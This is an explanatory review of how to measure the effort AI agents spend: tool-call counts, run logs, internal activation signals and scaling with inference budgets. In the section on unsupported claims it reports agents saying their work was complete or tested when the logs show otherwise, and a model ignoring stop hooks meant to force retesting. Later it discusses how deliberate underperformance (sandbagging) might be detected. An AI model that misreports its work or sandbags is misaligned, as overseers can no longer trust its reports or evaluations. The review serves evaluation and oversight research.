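The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning made it forget what it had done, repeat itself and choose odd tools, so the bug could have raised the number of calls while making the work worse. Skill lowers the number of calls, because a model that recognises a fault quickly needs fewer searches. *W&D* (2026) found that research agents did better and finished in fewer turns when they could make several calls at once, so a count of turns would have suggested that the better runs involved less effort.

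Experiments that limit the number of tool calls show that calls and results are only loosely connected. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool to search the web and another to open pages, and capped the use of each. The model answered questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. In one condition, the researchers also showed it a running count of its remaining calls and brief advice on how to use them.

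| Limit per tool | Count shown | Average searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 10.3% |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 12.6% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 12.8% |

Raising the call limit from 10 to 30 increased searches by 75% but barely improved accuracy. Raising it to 100 added less than half a search per question, because the agent usually stopped on its own once it had settled on an answer or concluded that it was stuck. Accuracy rose two points at that step, but the score at the 100-call limit varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so part of the rise may be noise.

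The last row is the most useful for measuring effort. With the same limit of 10 and less than one extra search, the agent's accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points. The model could therefore do better than its first result, but this was barely visible in the number of searches. The experiment doesn't show whether the count or the advice caused the improvement.

Later studies suggest that the benefit of more calls depends on what the agent does with them:

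- In *FS-Researcher* (2026), agents that wrote research reports in five rounds instead of three gathered 54% more sources, but their average quality score rose only from 51.2 to 52.4. As the budget grew, the extra calls went increasingly into new searches, while the reading of pages levelled off.
- *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests agents on improving another model through its training data. Claude Sonnet 5 reached its best result after spending about $75, then spent another $82 without beating it.
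- *Explore Before Committing* (2026) presents a search agent that follows several possible answers before choosing one. It improved accuracy with fewer tool calls than running complete searches independently.
- *Argus* (2026) is the main counterexample. It runs many searches in parallel and has a separate model combine the evidence, and its accuracy on BrowseComp kept climbing as the searchers' token use grew about a hundredfold.

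A low limit on tool calls can also rank agents incorrectly. *DeepStress* (2026) found that rankings by correct answers became reasonably stable only at around 50 tool calls, because some systems reach their best performance quickly and others need many searches. An evaluator who stopped every agent at ten calls would underestimate the ability of the slower ones.

The number of tool calls is most useful when the evaluator also checks what each call added. An agent may run ten nearly identical searches and find nothing new when reading the right file once could have answered the question. In the billing repair, opening the second file would have helped more than any number of further searches through the first.

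### Claims that the log does not support

A log can also show that an agent reported work it had not done. The simplest check is whether the agent edited a file after its last test and then reported that the tests pass. If so, it has not tested the version it delivered. *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks* describes a user's script that automates this check by blocking the agent from finishing if it has changed source files since the last test run. This is a better test than searching the agent's message for certain phrases, because it relies on what the agent did. However, the user complains that the model often ignored the instruction to go back and test.

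*AgentSWE* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to agents that had to build or improve other agents. The researchers counted a final report as unsupported only if the log, the delivered files or the feedback the agent had received contradicted it; a later failure on a hidden test was not enough. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed that the work was complete. The researchers found no contradictions in the 21 reports where the agent admitted failure or partial completion, so a reviewer with little time should start with the claims of success.

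In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both of its development cases. The log showed that the model had run the program several times, but never the version it delivered. Neither the final message nor a count of test runs would have revealed this, so a reviewer had to compare the delivered file with the versions in the log.

The rate of unsupported claims varies with the task and with what counts as a claim. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined coding agents that had to state whether they had verified their work. In one arm, 22 of 510 runs (4%) claimed verification without a relevant check after the last code change, compared with 32 of 510 (6%) in the other. The difference could be due to chance. An AI assistant with access to the overall results made these judgements, so the figures are less reliable than those from a blind review by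 people would be.

Deciding what a message claims is often the hard part. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested four coding agents, first flagged 15 messages for claiming more than the agent had done, and confirmed 13 after closer reading. One of the two false alarms was a message from Claude Code that began by saying the two functions were not implemented. In a more ambiguous case, which was confirmed, Codex CLI said that both functions were implemented, but it also said in the same message that its tests failed because a software package was missing.

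*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that long reports are even harder to check, because a single report can combine several steps and refer to different versions of the files. A statement that was true of an earlier version may be false of the delivered one. The paper cites a recommendation to tie each status report to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system.

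An unsupported claim does not show that the agent meant to deceive. The agent may have lost track of which version it tested, or training may have rewarded confident reports. Whatever the reason, the missing work is what matters for measuring effort.

Even when the record supports an agent's claim that it tested its work, the tests may have checked the wrong thing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) studied agents writing software for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend or carry heat. Some agents passed all of their own checks and then failed the independent ones. The researchers therefore examined all 249 completed attempts that had failed, to see what each agent had tested and how it had interpreted the results. In the billing repair, a log might show that ten tests passed after the last edit, even though none of them covered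 the second file.

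## Signals from inside the model

A run log shows what an agent did, but not how the model produced each word. Someone with access to the model's weights can study this by recording its activations. The amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on a token's content, but the amount by which later layers change the prediction can vary, as can the expected task length encoded in the activations before the model starts. Researchers have tried to measure effort from both.

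### Reading a prediction at each layer

After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for the current position, known as the hidden state. At the end it multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix that gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. It gives a provisional prediction at every layer:

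p<sub>t,l</sub> = softmax(W h<sub>t,l</sub>)

where h<sub>t,l</sub> is the hidden state for token t after layer l, W is the matrix, and p<sub>t,l</sub> is the resulting set of probabilities. If a model is about to complete "6 + 7 =", the provisional prediction might favour a common word in the early layers, some number in the middle ones, and "13" only near the end.

Unlike the probes that read a model's final answer, the logit lens needs no training and covers only the next token. Ordinary training does not require early layers to hold a prediction in a form the lens can read. An early layer may therefore already contain the answer in another form, and the lens would then show the prediction settling later than it did.

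### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) turn these provisional predictions into a measure of effort in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*. They assume that a prediction took more thought if it kept changing until the late layers than if it stopped changing early and left the remaining layers little to do.

They compare each layer's prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

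D<sub>t,l</sub> = H((p<sub>t,L</sub> + p<sub>t,l</sub>)/2) − ½H(p<sub>t,L</sub>) − ½H(p<sub>t,l</sub>)

where L is the last layer and H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical. Measured in bits, it is 1 when they have no token in common.

A token's settling layer is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. The token counts as a deep-thinking token if its settling layer is at or after layer 0.85 × L, rounded up. The deep-thinking ratio is the fraction of generated tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

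In a ten-layer model, 0.85 × 10 is 8.5, so only tokens that settle at layer 9 or 10 count. Suppose the model writes the five-token answer "The answer is 13." with these divergences:

| Token | Divergence at layers 1 to 10 | Settling layer | Deep-thinking token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.71, 0.48, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 2 | No |
| answer | 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.61, 0.47, 0.35, 0.22, 0.12, 0.05, 0 | 5 | No |
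| is | 0.80, 0.66, 0.43, 0.56, 0.62, 0.60, 0.57, 0.54, 0.31, 0 | 3 | No |
| 13 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.78, 0.64, 0.42, 0 | 9 | Yes |
| . | 0.66, 0.58, 0.44, 0.31, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 3 | No |

One token in five is deep, so the ratio is 0.2.

The rule counts a word as settled at the first layer where the divergence falls below the threshold, even if it rises again later. The prediction for "is" comes close to the final one at layer 3, moves away, and returns only at layer 9, so the rule counts it as settled at layer 3. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) requires the divergence to stay under the threshold at every later layer. By that rule, "is" settles at layer 9 and the ratio doubles to 0.4.

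Yauw and colleagues applied this version to three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with the same values of 0.5 and 0.85. Between 46% and 76% of all tokens counted as deep. In the two GPT-OSS-120B answers that Chen and colleagues print as examples, the ratios are 13.9% and 19.0%.

The two papers also differ on which tokens are deep. In an answer that Chen and colleagues plot layer by layer, words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while the numbers after an equals sign settle late. In the imitation models, the deep tokens were mostly spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". The papers used different rules and different models, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible. Either way, a high ratio may come from difficult steps in one model and from punctuation and function words in another.

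### What the ratio predicts

Chen and colleagues tested the measure on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 25 times. The team sorted the answers by deep-thinking ratio into five equal-sized bins, calculated the accuracy in each bin, and measured the correlation between ratio and accuracy across the bins.

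Averaged over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation with accuracy was 0.687. For token count it was −0.594, so longer answers were more often wrong. Self-certainty, the best of four measures of the model's confidence, reached 0.605. It measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

The deep-thinking ratio's lead over length is smaller than their scores of 0.687 and −0.594 suggest, because anyone who knows that long answers tend to be wrong can prefer short ones. Preferring short answers scores +0.594, and it beat the ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations. Much of the ratio's advantage comes from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer answers were better on three of the four benchmarks and preferring short ones failed badly. In the other 29 combinations, preferring short answers averaged 0.73 and the ratio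 averaged 0.68. The ratio's direction is more dependable, since it was negative in only two combinations, and its user doesn't have to know beforehand whether long answers are good or bad.

Each correlation is also based on only five bins, so it has to exceed about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The average over 32 combinations is more reliable, though the combinations share models and questions. Binning also hides the scatter among individual answers, as averaging did in the comparison of token counts with human response times, so an evaluator can't judge from a correlation of 0.687 between bins how much to trust the ratio of one run.

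The choice of distance also matters a great deal. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the correlation was 0.869 for the Jensen–Shannon version and −0.698 for a version using Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the numerical instability of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the correlation for a property as basic as effort should not change sign with such a technical choice.

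A larger problem is that the ratio was tested against accuracy, and a model can be right with hardly any effort if it remembers the answer. The experiments in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* show that the ratio helps predict which answers are right, but measures of confidence do so nearly as well without measuring effort. A plain-language summary of the paper, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, nevertheless presents the ratio as a way to tell whether an AI "is genuinely thinking hard rather than just being wordy". Chen and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that the last layers mainly make fine adjustments to a prediction, which would make late settling a doubtful sign of hard thinking.

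When the team ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort, the ratio fell as the effort setting rose, while accuracy improved. The paper attributes this to the model spreading its work over more tokens at higher settings, so that each token needs less revision in the late layers. If so, the ratio measures how concentrated the work is rather than how much the model does in total. For this reason, the paper warns that the ratio may not be comparable between models or between modes of one model.

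Two answers in the paper, both by GPT-OSS-120B to the same geometry problem from AIME 2025, show how much a ratio can differ from a total.

| Answer | Tokens | Deep-thinking ratio | Deep-thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,725 | 19.0% | about 710 |
| Wrong | 27,724 | 13.9% | about 3,850 |

The wrong answer contains more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens. At the end, the model writes "Given limited time, I will output placeholder" and guesses. An evaluator would rank this as the lower-effort run if they looked only at the ratio, but far higher if they counted deep-thinking tokens.

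### What the first 50 tokens can show

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among answers. They generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took the most common result among those. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this method got 94.7% of AIME 2025 questions right using half as many tokens as a vote among all 48 answers, which got 92.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. A second table lists the full vote at 90.0% with the same number of tokens, which suggests how uncertain these scores are.

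The method made this saving by calculating the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each answer, then abandoning the less promising half of the answers. The result was 94.7% with 50 tokens and 94.0% with complete answers.

The ratio at 50 tokens is useful for making answers cheaper, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of effort. At that point the model has barely restated the problem in a run that will last thousands of tokens, so the ratio cannot reflect the amount of work the model went on to do. It may reflect how the model begins, which also revealed the effort setting in the experiment by Carlon and colleagues. Part of the result may also come from voting itself, since a vote among a random half of the answers would save as many tokens, and the main comparison does not include such a vote.

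### Multiple Token Divergence

A different approach is to test whether a much smaller computation would have produced the same prediction. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Multiple Token Divergence* to replace an earlier measure called prediction of hidden states (PHi).

To calculate PHi, researchers split a model in two and insert an extra layer between the lower and upper parts. At each token, this layer converts the output of the lower part into a slightly noisy code, z<sub>t</sub>. A small module tries to predict that code from the earlier codes alone. The measure is

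PHi(t) = D<sub>KL</sub>( q(z<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) ‖ p(z<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>0</sub>, …, z<sub>t−1</sub>) )

where x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>t</sub> are the tokens so far, q is the distribution of the code given those tokens, p is the small module's guess, and D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far the guess was off. A high value means that the model's internal state changed in a way its own history did not predict. The method is intrusive, however. The inserted layer can make the model worse and requires further training, which can be unstable, and the result depends heavily on where the layer goes.

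Multiple Token Divergence leaves the model as it is. Some developers already equip their models with a small extra prediction head, often a single layer, which can draft tokens for speculative decoding. The head receives the main model's result for the previous position and the newest token, but not the main model's processing of that token. The measure compares the two predictions:

MTD(t) = D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>head</sub>) = Σ<sub>v</sub> π(v) log( π(v) / π<sub>head</sub>(v) )

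where π(v) is the probability that the full model gives to token v, and π<sub>head</sub>(v) is the head's. Suppose the full model gives "13" a probability of 0.9 and "12" a probability of 0.1. If the head gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.65 bits, and the full model's layers evidently mattered. If the head gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.003 bits, and the shortcut would have done almost as well.

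The head needs the newest token as input because the divergence would otherwise react to trivial new information. Suppose a model reads either random tokens or one token repeated forever. A single token is enough to tell which kind of text it is, and working that out is easy, yet the prediction jumps from "any token" to "this one token". A head without the newest token would miss that jump, and the divergence would be very large.

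Herrmann and colleagues tested the measure on small models that they trained from scratch on five tasks:

- reciting memorised sequences
- continuing sequences from ten known artificial languages
- continuing sequences from an unknown artificial language, whose rules the model has to infer from the text so far
- predicting random tokens
- copying stretches of random tokens that occur twice

Of the five tasks, only the one with the unknown language requires the model to work something out. With access to the newest token, the divergence was high on that task and low on the other four. Without that access, the divergence was also high on the ten known languages. It also rose with the complexity of the unknown language, with a correlation of 0.524 after the team controlled for how predictable the text was.

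This tests a measure of effort better than accuracy does, because the researchers designed the tasks and knew which one needed more computation. But the setup is very different from a large model writing software.

On real mathematics the effect is much weaker. The team had MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi that comes with a suitable head, solve each problem ten times from the MATH benchmark, which grades difficulty from level 1 to level 5. The divergence rose with the level, but the correlation was only 0.199, so difficulty accounted for about 4% of the variation. For Mistral 7B, to which the team added heads of three sizes, the correlation was 0.05 or less. These correlations are reliably above zero, but far too small to judge a single answer by.

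The team then paired a correct with an incorrect answer to the same problem. Choosing the answer with the lower divergence picked the correct one 67.1% of the time for MiMo-7B and about 57% to 58% of the time for Mistral. (One figure caption in the paper has the opposite direction, but the text and table both match the direction given here.) Choosing the answer whose wording was more predictable to the model did better, at 73.3% for MiMo-7B, and this measure needs no extra head.

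### Within one problem and across many

Herrmann and colleagues found that the divergence is higher on hard math problems but lower in correct answers. Both can be true because the first result compares different problems, and harder ones need more computation on average. The second compares attempts at the same problem, where a high divergence can mean that the model used a complicated approach or lost its way. Wang found a similar pattern in token counts, with models reasoning somewhat longer on harder puzzles and longer still on failed attempts.

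Distinguishing comparisons across questions from comparisons within one question does not resolve the conflict between Multiple Token Divergence and the deep-thinking ratio, which is higher in correct answers. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they sorted the answers into bins separately for each question. If they mixed questions together, the high-ratio bins probably contain many easy questions, so the ratio would tend to fall as difficulty rises, while Multiple Token Divergence goes up. If they sorted within each question, then correct attempts have a higher deep-thinking ratio but lower Multiple Token Divergence.

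The selection experiment suggests that the two measures really do disagree about answers to the same question, because choosing answers with high ratios did slightly better than a full vote. But the experiments used different models as well as different measures, so the models may explain the disagreement. In earlier work, a Llama model's correct answers had high PHi values, and Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models tend to oversimplify and others to overcomplicate. Calculating both measures on the same answers could settle the matter, and MiMo-7B has everything this requires.

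How misleading a mixture of problems can be is clear from Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Bulut examined claims that a model's activations show early on whether an attempt will succeed. Such studies usually report a figure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. For a mixture of problems, it breaks down as

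AUROC = λ × AUROC<sub>within</sub> + (1 − λ) × AUROC<sub>between</sub>

where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If a study has one attempt per problem, λ is 0, and a high score may reflect nothing except which problems are easy.

Bulut rebuilt one such probe for a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Using the activations at the first four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 on a mixture of mathematics problems, but 0.496, no better than chance, on repeated attempts at the same problem. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem scored 0.873 on 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1.

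In three of the 22 problems that Bulut examined closely, however, a probe fitted to each problem separately could distinguish failures from successes within the first four tokens, with scores between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. That is low effort in a fairly ordinary sense, and it was detectable in the activations. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of 2,178 failures, and Bulut found them in an analysis added after the planned ones.

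### Reasoning length before reasoning starts

A third kind of signal indicates how long the model will reason. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow. On MATH problems not used to train the probe, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for models of several sizes.

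They then looked for the signal behind this. For each difficulty level from 2 to 5, they took the average activations and subtracted the average for level 1. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew larger with difficulty. To test whether this direction affects reasoning, they added it to the activations or subtracted it while the model worked:

h′ = h + λr

where h is the original hidden state, r is the average of the four differences, and λ, between −0.2 and 0.2, sets the strength.

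Subtracting the direction shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, but did not change the length of the final answer. Adding it lengthened the reasoning, and a moderate addition raised average scores on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The direction worked mainly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. On easy questions, cutting a large part of the reasoning did not hurt accuracy, which suggests that much of it was unnecessary.

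Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning. The steering experiment shows that this signal influences when a model stops, but planning is a stronger claim, because a model that only registers how hard a question looks would give the same correlation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) also reads difficulty from the activations at the end of the prompt, and finds that difficulty is generally no easier to read there in reasoning models than in comparable ordinary models. The ability to recognise a hard question may therefore predate the reasoning training.

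The method also cannot explain why one run on a prompt was shorter than another. The model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same in both runs, so the forecast is the same too. It can only estimate how long the model usually reasons about such a question.

What happens after that point can greatly change the length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the first word of the reasoning in three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was much longer than reasoning that began with "To" or "First". The team took the first 200 tokens of existing runs, changed only the first token, and let the models continue.

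| Model and change of first token | Remaining tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, long opening replaced by "To" | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| Llama-8B, long opening replaced by "First" | 1,348 → 666 | 89.0% → 85.9% |
| Qwen-1.5B, short opening replaced by "Okay" | 48 → 510 | 74.1% → 75.4% |

The other 199 tokens were identical, so the effect did not come from differences in the text that followed the first word. Liu and colleagues traced it to a small number of later positions where the model's prediction was especially sensitive to the first token. When they blocked those positions from drawing on the first token, the difference in length between outputs beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%.

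One randomly chosen word can make one run a third as long as another, with a difference in accuracy of about two points. Both runs start from the same activations, and the question and the model's ability are the same. For an evaluator with a single unusually short run, this is an innocent explanation to rule out first.

Changing the length of the reasoning directly gives similar results. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes another direction in the activations, connected with finishing. Researchers could smoothly lengthen or shorten the reasoning by shifting the activations along this direction. Small shifts changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. With large shifts, the reasoning kept getting longer, but the model began to repeat itself and the extra text wasn't useful.

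A forecast of success may be more useful than a forecast of length. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a model's activations before its first word are a better predictor of whether it will solve a problem than human ratings of difficulty. When the model was allowed more reasoning, the length of that reasoning followed the human ratings more closely and was greater on problems the model was likely to fail. If a model fails a problem when its activations indicate that it normally solves similar ones, an evaluator has some reason to suspect a shortfall in effort. But the forecast is an average over problems, and Bulut's results suggest it may be of little use in a single case.

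### Who can take these readings

All these measures require access that customers of closed models don't have. The deep-thinking ratio needs the hidden state at every layer for every token it covers. Multiple Token Divergence needs the complete output probabilities of the model and of a matching head. If the model has no such head, someone has to train one, which took 9 to 11 hours on a single consumer graphics card for Mistral 7B. The forecast of reasoning length needs activations at only one position, but training its probe requires a large set of earlier runs. An outside evaluator of a closed model would have to persuade the developer to take the readings, and would then have to trust the result, as with hidden token counts.

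Someone with that access could also influence the reading. Herrmann and colleagues describe a way to steer a model towards or away from tokens to which the full model assigns a high probability and the small head a low one. Steering slightly towards these tokens gave the best overall scores for creative writing, but in preliminary experiments the method did not clearly improve large models' reasoning. A run steered towards these tokens could look computationally demanding without producing better output.

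The papers that introduce the deep-thinking ratio, Multiple Token Divergence and the forecast of reasoning length report no tests on a model that was deliberately holding back. It isn't clear whether holding back would raise or lower these measures. A model that works out the correct answer and then picks a plausible wrong one might show more late revision than an honest model, while one that decides at the start to guess might show less and so look like a model answering from memory. The forecast of length might also change, because it depends on the whole prompt, including any passage that gives the model a reason to fail.

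Anyone with an open model can run the simple experiment needed to test whether a measure detects sandbagging. They would give the model the same questions under ordinary instructions and with a reason to underperform, along with other questions it cannot answer, and repeat each condition many times. The measure would be useful if it separated deliberate failures from failures caused by inability, on questions and reasons to underperform that were not used to set its threshold. Researchers have already run tests of this kind on probes trained to detect deception.

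## How results change when the budget is raised

A simpler test than measuring a model's internals, which requires access to its weights, is to run the model at different budgets. The evaluator gives it the same tasks at several token budgets and plots the share it solves against the logarithm of the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there understates what the model can do.

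Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt, and gains 5 percentage points each time the budget doubles. Its score with B million tokens is

S(B) = 40 + 5 log<sub>2</sub> B

Ten million tokens is about 3.3 doublings from 1 million, so the model would solve about 57%. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million would have measured a score 17 percentage points lower. The curve has to flatten eventually, because at this rate it would reach 100% at about 4 billion tokens.

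Evaluators can measure results at several budgets with a single batch of runs. They give every attempt the largest budget, record the token count at which it first succeeds, and count how many successes came within each smaller limit. This assumes that the model works the same way whatever the limit. A model that sees how many tokens it has left may pace itself, so the first million tokens of a long run can differ from a run limited to a million.

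### The first cyber study

Evaluators used to keep budgets small because many agents lost track of long tasks and gained little from extra tokens. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this was no longer true for hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular, on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. AISI also condensed earlier parts of each run so a long history would fit in the model's context.

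In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, as in the invented example, and newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If testing had stopped at 10 million, those tasks would have seemed too hard for the models.

An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and no run cost more than $60. Repetition made the testing expensive, because ten attempts at each of 70 tasks cost about $7,000 per model. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

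To choose a budget, Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 20 attempts produce one success with a budget of $2 per attempt, eight with $10 and nine with $30. If each attempt uses its full budget, the cost per success is $40, $25 and about $67, respectively. The $10 budget has the lowest cost per success, but it doesn't show the most the model can do. In a test of dangerous abilities, the additional success at $30 may matter more than the higher cost.

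### Beyond hacking tasks

In June 2026, AISI researchers extended the method to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). They tested three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), all at a high effort setting with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, it was told after each answer whether the answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it earned), and in the other five it was told only that the program had saved its answer.

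A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. On the benchmarks with right and wrong answers, the attempt succeeded if any answer was right. Another model checked the answers and ended the attempt if at least three in a row were essentially the same.

| Benchmark | Usual published limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
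| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In the paper's data from AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

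The gains on software are larger when measured from a lower starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion post, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. (The post doesn't say whether that means percentage points.) McFadyen and colleagues found small gains because they started from the top of the range that published tests allow. For TerminalBench, they started from 7.3 million tokens, their estimate of what a model uses in 3.3 hours. That is the longest time limit on any task, but the median limit is 15 minutes. On most tasks, published tests therefore probably stop well below 7.3 million tokens, where raising the budget improves results more.

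The scoring rule counts a task as solved if any of the model's answers is right. This is generous, because a user who receives several different answers may not know which is right. When the team counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The rule is suitable for studying what a model can achieve, but it overstates what a customer would get from one reply.

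### A steeper trend at larger budgets

The budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when estimating this. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed limit makes models comparable over time, but that this one understates what they can do.

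At 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the previous year is about 60% steeper. The horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

The direction of this result is credible, since newer models also gained more from extra tokens in other tests, but its size is much less certain. In AISI's earlier post, the longest hacking task took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task the institute tested. AISI also reported in that post that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon.

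A fixed token limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew roughly as time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

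### How far the curves go

Nobody has found a general point at which more tokens stop helping. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all of them kept improving. But their gains shrank at the larger budgets, until extra tokens helped less than they would have if used on new, independent attempts.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Its evidence is a graph of the average score of the ten best models in each band of token use. Those ten models can differ from band to band, so the graph doesn't show that any single model stopped improving. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, writes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, does not yet know where the limits are. Large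 software projects that divide into parts seem to benefit more than other tasks.

### Three histories behind one low score

A failed run can end in any of three ways, and only the first is a fault of the budget.

| What happened | What the log shows at the end | Effect of a higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| The budget cut the run off | The run hit the limit while still making progress | The result improves |
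| The model stopped with budget left | It declared the task finished, gave up or repeated itself | Little or none |
| The model used everything and failed | The run hit the limit without getting closer | The result stays low |

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three. Ten models were asked to label millions of items with a budget of 5 million tokens. This was far too few to consider the items one by one, so the agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, eight of them without having delivered the required file. The other 39 ended because the agent declared the task complete.

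The team then repeated those 21 runs without enforcing the limit. Claude Opus 5's average score for recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the budget had probably lowered its score. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 at judging how well products match a search. It still reached only about half the score it gets when judging items one at a time, so something besides the budget was wrong. Each run was repeated only once, so luck may account for part of either change.

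Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the clearest case of a model stopping early. When it opened the input file, the output showed 49 lines and a warning that the display was incomplete, but the model treated those lines as the whole file. It labelled the 49 items and finished with almost 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left, so raising the budget to 50 million would not have helped.

Attempts also often ended early in the AISI study. Among attempts that failed even though the model knew its answers were wrong, the check for repeated answers ended about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. The token limit ended the rest. These percentages don't show whether a model that kept submitting the same wrong answer had run out of ideas or had stopped looking for them.

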